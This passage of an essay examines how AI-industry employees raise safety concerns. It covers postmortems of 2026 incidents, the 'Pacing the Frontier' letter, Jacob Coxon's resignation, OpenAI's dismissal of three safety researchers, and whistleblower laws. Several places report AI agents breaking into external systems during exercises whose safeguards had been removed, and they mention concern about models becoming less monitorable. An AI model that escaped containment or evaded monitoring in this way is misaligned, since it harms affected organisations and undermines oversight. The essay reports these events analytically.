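Companies also decide how to describe their own failures. In July, Anthropic said that, in keeping with a "blameless postmortem culture", it would approach the fixes as if the responsibility were its alone. This is close to the no-blame culture that the Nordic engineers wanted, and it probably makes staff more willing to help. But outsiders can't tell from the account whether an engineer at either company had suggested checking the connection, or what answer she got. Anthropic has agreed to an investigation by METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, and will let employees share confidential information with it. The investigation could provide the engineers' side if METR asks for it and publishes it.

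Once people know how a case ended, the warning signs look clearer than they were. Suppose an exercise has 200 settings that could be wrong, and each takes an hour to check. After one of them causes a break-in, an hour seems very little time, but beforehand the team would have had to spend 200 hours, or five working weeks, to be sure of catching it. This defence is weak for Anthropic, because the company had removed safeguards on the assumption that the exercise was isolated from the internet, and it should have checked that assumption whatever happened later. The defence is stronger for OpenAI's choice of research question, which would have seemed unremarkable in almost any list of tasks.

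Documents written before the outcome are the best protection against hindsight. Ofqual published its account of the model's limits four days before it abandoned the method, so the evidence that it knew about them doesn't depend on later memories. The public accounts of the 2026 incidents were all written after the harm, so it is harder to tell what engineers knew when they set up the tests.

Anthony Albanese, Australia's prime minister, called the direct effects of the Medicare breach minor but the incident "completely unacceptable", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). His government plans an AI safety regulator that could penalise companies for failing to report cybersecurity incidents quickly. It has also accepted 18 recommendations from a review whose full text it hasn't released. One is to consider changing the criminal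 law, possibly by making it an offence for a company to fail to take reasonable steps to prevent its model from doing harm. To decide whether a company's steps were reasonable, a court would need to know what its engineers had checked, what they had warned about and who had responded to them before the model ran.

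## Public dissent: letters, resignations and dismissals as evidence

A court or regulator usually needs a company's records to find out what its engineers warned about before a harm occurred. Occasionally engineers publish their warnings themselves, in an open letter or a resignation post. Readers can reasonably treat these public warnings like medical case reports, in which a doctor describes one unusual patient in detail. They can establish that something happens and what the people involved lost, but not how common it is.

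### Two earlier cases at Google

In 2018, several thousand Google employees signed a letter to their chief executive opposing Project Maven, a contract under which Google's AI helped the US military analyse drone footage. They objected to the purpose of the work, and about a dozen people resigned over it. Google decided not to renew the contract and published principles that ruled out AI for weapons, but dropped that pledge in February 2025. In 2026, staff at Google and OpenAI signed a joint letter on military AI. According to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter urging limits*, their employers were reportedly negotiating to accept a military arrangement that Anthropic had rejected. The Maven protest shows that a large group of employees can stop a contract, though the policy it won lasted less than seven years.

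Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's ethical AI team, left in December 2020 after a dispute over a paper on the risks of large language models. Managers told her to withdraw it or remove the names of Google staff. She asked who had objected and why, and set conditions for staying. Google said it had accepted her resignation, while she said it had fired her. The company's head of research said the paper had ignored relevant work. More than 2,000 colleagues signed a protest, and the chief executive apologised for the distrust her departure had caused.

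### What the July letter asked for

On 28 July 2026, over a thousand employees of leading AI companies published a statement called *Pacing the Frontier*. The signatories asked the US government to back international work on "technical and governance tools" for controlling how fast automated AI development moves, according to the full text reproduced in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*. They wanted the means to slow down later. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) likewise reports a request for tools to use if a slowdown ever became necessary. Many people heard of the statement as a broader demand to slow AI down, which is how CNN described it in a story that ABC11 carried as *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026).

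According to the signatories, the leading companies believe they are close to automating AI research. Once they do, AI systems could become more capable faster than people can learn to understand or control them. Society might then need more time, but each company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone, and nobody has the tools to coordinate a slowdown. The signatories didn't specify the tools, but one example might be a way to check that a rival's data centre isn't training a larger model than its owner had agreed to.

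It is debatable whether this counts as dissent. Anthropic's chief executive signed, and Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the statement. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said his company had helped shape its language, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Meta declined to comment, although its chief AI scientist had signed, and Google didn't immediately reply to CNN. Most signatories probably took little risk, so the letter is poor evidence of what they would sign against their employer's wishes. Even so, nearly a quarter (267 of 1,134) withheld their names in the copy of the list that akrolsmir saved on the first day (*Pacing the Frontier*, 2026). Some may have feared their managers, and others may just have wanted to avoid attention from strangers online.

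The 70 comments in that copy show how much the signatories disagreed. Micah Carroll of OpenAI thought the world might soon urgently want a coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic didn't think the current pace was dangerous yet, but said he had seen it put pressure on laboratories "to cut corners on safety". Most of the comments are about the future, and his is one of the few about conditions inside the companies.

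Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thought the letter's wording was far too soft. He argued that if experts disagreed about a bridge the way they disagree about AI, the authorities would close it at once. thezvi agreed that the letter understated the danger but thought the vagueness was worth accepting to get so many signatures.

The number of signatures is weak evidence of how many employees agree with the letter. An estimate quoted by thezvi, based on LinkedIn headcounts, is that 9.8% of Anthropic's employees, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google's AI staff had signed by the first evening, or about 4% overall. If only one in ten of those who agreed signed, about 40% agreed. People may not have signed because they opposed the request, hadn't seen it, were afraid, or thought, as Soares did, that it was too weak. The organisers also seem to have concentrated on well-known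 names, though the list includes a recruiter and an account executive as well as engineers. The difference between Anthropic and Google could reflect their employees' views or just how the letter circulated.

The count kept rising, to 1,324 by the time Willison wrote about it a few days later. An effect on development is harder to see. After the summer's break-ins, OpenAI and Anthropic took steps to pause some training while they investigated. But Nolan (2026) writes in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* that OpenAI told reporters it had begun training a significantly more powerful model on 28 August, a month after the letter came out. That doesn't contradict the letter, because the signatories hadn't asked for a pause.

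### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Jacob Coxon of Anthropic signed the July letter and resigned six weeks later. He had spent three years on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a language model, mostly at OpenAI. *A Blunt Warning from an AI Researcher Who Just Quit Anthropic* (Revkin, 2026) reproduces a post in which he wrote, "Neither company is acting responsibly." He accused both companies of racing towards AI that improves itself. He thought OpenAI's staff hadn't grasped the stakes, while Anthropic's staff had but were trying to build such AI first because they believed no rival would be as careful.

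Coxon also said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with competitors, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). His objection was that a company under pressure to race will eventually have to skip steps. Unlike the insurance engineer who lost his job over rounded coordinates, Coxon was not reporting a particular fault that someone could check.

He left after four months, two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested. Critics often dismiss warnings from AI companies as a way of making the product sound powerful, and he pointed out that he no longer gained from a higher valuation of Anthropic. He still owns part of OpenAI, so he would benefit from enthusiasm about AI in general, though he attacked OpenAI too. Giving up money is good evidence that he meant what he said, but it doesn't make his forecast more accurate.

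Huamani (2026) reported in *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* that neither company immediately answered requests for comment. Anthropic had said shortly before that it was acting to "prioritize safety over speed when the two are in tension". According to Nolan, executives at both companies have taken the position that safety and capability don't inherently conflict. More powerful models seem to follow users' intentions better most of the time, though their failures can be more serious.

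Two of Coxon's senior colleagues replied in public, and both largely agreed with him. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment science, put the chance that AI kills everyone within ten years at more than 10%. He believed the company "is trying its best" but that it had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. Cal Newport, who quotes the reply, found such responses more shocking than the resignation. Samuel Marks, who leads another Anthropic safety team, wrote in a personal capacity that more senior employees tend to be more worried. Hubinger's figure is one expert's judgement. In a 2022 survey of machine-learning researchers that Nolan cites, the typical respondent gave a 5% chance of extinction or something similarly severe.

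More than 100 million people saw the posts within about a day, and within three days *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026) reported alarm among lawmakers. Three senators with very different views on AI then backed the same bill, according to *Anthropic insider's viral resignation reaches congress* (The News International, 2026). The speaker of New York's city council asked Coxon to testify at an October hearing on a package of AI bills (*Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing*, The Straits Times, 2026).

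Coxon wasn't the only cause of this, because the break-ins had already alarmed politicians. The sponsors of three state laws called the agents' behaviour a "warning shot" in *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (New York State Assembly, 2026), dated five days before he resigned. Researchers had also publicly quit both OpenAI and Anthropic in February, according to *AI safety shake-up* (Barrett, 2026), and Gizmodo reported that one of them had written that "the world is in peril". Fortune (2026) counts Coxon's resignation as at least the fifth notable exit or mass statement over safety since 2023. His drew a larger audience than the earlier ones, and senior people who still worked at the company said he was right, which was also new.

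### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Around the start of October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers: Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. On 8 October they published a letter to the bodies that oversee safety at the company. Unlike Coxon, they had not chosen to leave. The dispute is largely about whether they were doing their jobs.

Korbak, Wang and Balesni each give an account in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*. Korbak was the technical contact for METR, the independent evaluator investigating the break-in at Hugging Face. Balesni was working with other companies on commitments to keep models monitorable, meaning that people can still tell what a model is doing, partly by reading its written reasoning. He says he kept his managers informed and removed sensitive details before sharing anything. Wang had access to an executive's email for recruiting. She says she had asked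 the IT department to remove that access, but it failed to do so, and that when she accidentally opened a sensitive message, she told the executive within minutes. All three deny leaking a story about less monitorable models to the press.

*OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (CBS News, 2026) quotes OpenAI's statement that a thorough investigation found the three researchers had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". The company also said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", and that its work requires a high degree of trust. Chan notes in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) that the company gave no details. Korbak said OpenAI told him he was fired over how he communicated with METR, but nothing more specific. Balesni believes OpenAI fired the researchers for putting safety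 ahead of its short-term interests.

OpenAI has legitimate reasons for strict rules. Its models have broken into other companies' systems, and safety researchers see some of the most sensitive information it holds. An employer also can't freely publish what it knows about people it has dismissed. But all three say they were doing authorised work or made an honest mistake, and they put their names to details that OpenAI could contradict.

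In Korbak's case, the main disagreement is over the word "clear". The researchers say the Hugging Face investigation was unprecedented and that OpenAI was writing its policies during it. If so, Korbak could have broken a rule in good faith, or followed one that changed afterwards. The text and dates of the policies would do much to settle this. Wang's case depends more on facts that email logs and IT requests should show. As with Gebru, outsiders have two accounts and no documents to check them against.

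The researchers also say the dismissals have made their former colleagues afraid to speak. That is plausible even if OpenAI is right about the three, because an employee who doesn't know what the researchers did wrong can't tell whether her own calls with an outside auditor are safe. But the evidence for this fear is second-hand, and frightened employees are the least likely to say so. OpenAI could reduce employees' uncertainty without discussing anyone's case by publishing its rules for working with outsiders, as the researchers ask. They also want the company to keep Altman's promise of 12 September to give independent evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's, and to avoid developments that make its models harder to monitor.

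### Staying, speaking and quitting

Coxon objected to the speed and direction of his industry, and he couldn't measure the harm he feared because it hadn't happened. An engineer who finds that a hiring tool rejects older applicants can count them, propose a fix and ask for two weeks to test it, but Coxon had no comparable fix to propose. To address his objection, a company would have to do less of its core work, and even that might achieve little on its own. If the leading laboratory is three months ahead and pauses for six, its nearest rival will overtake it, and the pause will delay the frontier by only about three months. Many employees who share his fears therefore think they can do more good by staying.

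Marks is one of them. He agrees with Coxon about the danger, and says he does safety research at Anthropic because he hopes to make the worst outcomes less likely. Their different choices are partly explained by their jobs, and two people with identical beliefs could reasonably make opposite decisions for this reason. The effect of staying depends on how a person's work differs from what a replacement would do. If a pretraining researcher leaves, the company hires another and the next model perhaps arrives slightly later, whereas a safety researcher's replacement may care less about safety.

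Employees at these companies also have unusual bargaining power. *Researchers United?*, an early 2025 Brookings essay by a venture capitalist, cites an estimate that perhaps 100 people in the world knew how to build a state-of-the-art model. When the board of one laboratory fired its staff's boss, they threatened to leave en masse and got him back. The essay concedes that a single employee may be unable to stop a release, because executives control the budgets. Employees' bargaining power may be shrinking. Alex Cloud of Anthropic wrote next to his signature in July that he no longer writes code and gives Claude high-level instructions. If models can do more of the research, companies have less reason to fear a walkout.

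The argument for staying is also convenient. An engineer with unvested shares has a financial reason to believe that she is a good influence, and Coxon describes Anthropic as reasoning in a similar way that it must stay in the race because others would be worse. If the staff of every laboratory think like this, all the laboratories keep racing. An engineer could test her own motives by writing down in advance what would make her leave, and by asking each year what her presence has changed.

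Employees who speak out without resigning can inform the public and keep their knowledge current. Hubinger, for example, can say that Anthropic has no plan for superintelligence and still be there to see whether it makes one, whereas a former employee's knowledge goes out of date within months. But employees can do this only if their employer tolerates it, so the OpenAI dismissals matter even to people who have never spoken to METR. Speaking out can also replace action if a company treats its employees' warnings as proof of its honesty and continues as before.

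People who quit are free of the conflict of interest and stop contributing to work they think is wrong. The second is a reason to quit even if someone else takes the job, since people generally regard doing harm as worse than failing to prevent it. A resignation can also attract attention that an internal memo would not, as Coxon's did, but a person can do it only once. The economist Albert Hirschman pointed out in 1970 that when the people who care most about a problem leave first, the organisation loses the ones who would have complained about it.

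### Why some engineers oppose slowing down

Some engineers think a slowdown would do harm, but a few of them still signed the July letter. Dylan Moore, who works on robotics at OpenAI, wrote that the United States should keep its lead and not slow down while competitors advance. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing could do more harm than good without proper care, but signed because a planned attempt would be better than a panicked one. Luke Drago of Thinking Machines, an AI company, feared that many proposals for a pause would put control of AI in a few hands. Brandon Houghton of OpenAI worried that rules covering only public models would push the most advanced ones out of sight.

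Another objection is that people will die because of a delay, since AI may speed up medical progress. Suppose new treatments would have saved a million people who died because of a year's delay. The delay would still save more lives on average than were lost if it lowered the chance of human extinction by more than 0.0125 percentage points (1 million ÷ 8 billion people alive). Anyone who takes Hubinger's 10% seriously will therefore not find the medical argument decisive, as long as the delay makes AI even slightly safer.

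The opponents' better argument is that slowing down could increase the risk if the careful companies do it and a reckless one takes the lead. People would then die both from the delay itself and from the added risk. This is why the July signatories asked for an international arrangement rather than a promise from their own employers. The two camps disagree less about whether safety matters than about whether governments could make such an arrangement work, and particularly whether China would keep to it. Michael Thiessen of Google thought China had shown a desire to cooperate, while Alex Zhao of OpenAI saw an arms race with China as the larger threat. Their technical expertise doesn't give either of them much insight into that question.

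### What whistleblower law covers

In 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, six of them anonymous, asked companies to stop using agreements that forbid criticism over risks, as The Hill reported. They complained that "broad confidentiality agreements" kept them from raising concerns with anyone but the companies. The Nordic engineers had called for whistleblower protection four years earlier. The law now gives them some of what they wanted, but ordinary whistleblower rules mostly protect reports of lawbreaking, and many of the risks that worry AI engineers involve no lawbreaking.

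| Law | Whom it protects | Which concerns qualify | Who may receive the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU whistleblower directive, which covers the AI Act through Article 87 (since August 2026) | Employees, contractors, former staff and job applicants | Reasonable suspicion of a breach, including conduct that defeats a rule's purpose | The company or an authority, and in some cases the public |
| California's SB 53 (since January 2026) | Employees of frontier AI developers who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents | A breach of SB 53, or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk | The state attorney general, a federal authority, or people in the company with authority to act |
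| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (US Senate bill, as introduced in May 2025) | Current and former employees and contractors | A breach of federal law, certain security lapses, or a failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger | Regulators, the attorney general, Congress or a supervisor |

The EU directive doesn't protect engineers who raise concerns about lawful risks, such as a complaint that the whole industry is moving too fast. But the AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, so an engineer could use the directive to report that her employer had skipped such an assessment. If she goes public, the directive protects her only in certain situations, for example if she has already reported the problem and nobody took appropriate action, or if she reasonably believes the danger to the public is imminent.

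California's law goes further, because a danger can qualify even if the company has broken no rule. The danger must be a catastrophic risk, meaning one that could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Large developers must also give these employees an anonymous way to report such dangers internally and update them monthly on the company's response. If an employee shows that a protected report contributed to her dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway.

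None of this would have helped Coxon much. His job was to train models, not to manage safety incidents, and he posted a general warning to everyone on X. The three OpenAI researchers fit the definition of a protected employee better. But METR is a private organisation, so talking to it isn't the same as reporting to an authority. The researchers would also have to show that OpenAI punished them for a report that the law protects. OpenAI denies that it punished them for raising concerns.

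The engineer on the hiring tool has even less protection in California, because unfair rejections fall far below the threshold for a catastrophe. In the EU, she can already report a breach of data-protection law under the directive. The directive will cover breaches of the AI Act's rules for hiring tools only once those rules apply, in December 2027.

The federal bill would protect more people than SB 53, because it isn't limited to safety staff or to the largest developers. It had sponsors from both parties, but Congress had not passed it by the end of 2025. As introduced, it would require a "substantial and specific" danger. An engineer would have a good claim under that wording if she could name the model, the test it failed and the manager who ignored the result, but not if she simply thought her industry should slow down.
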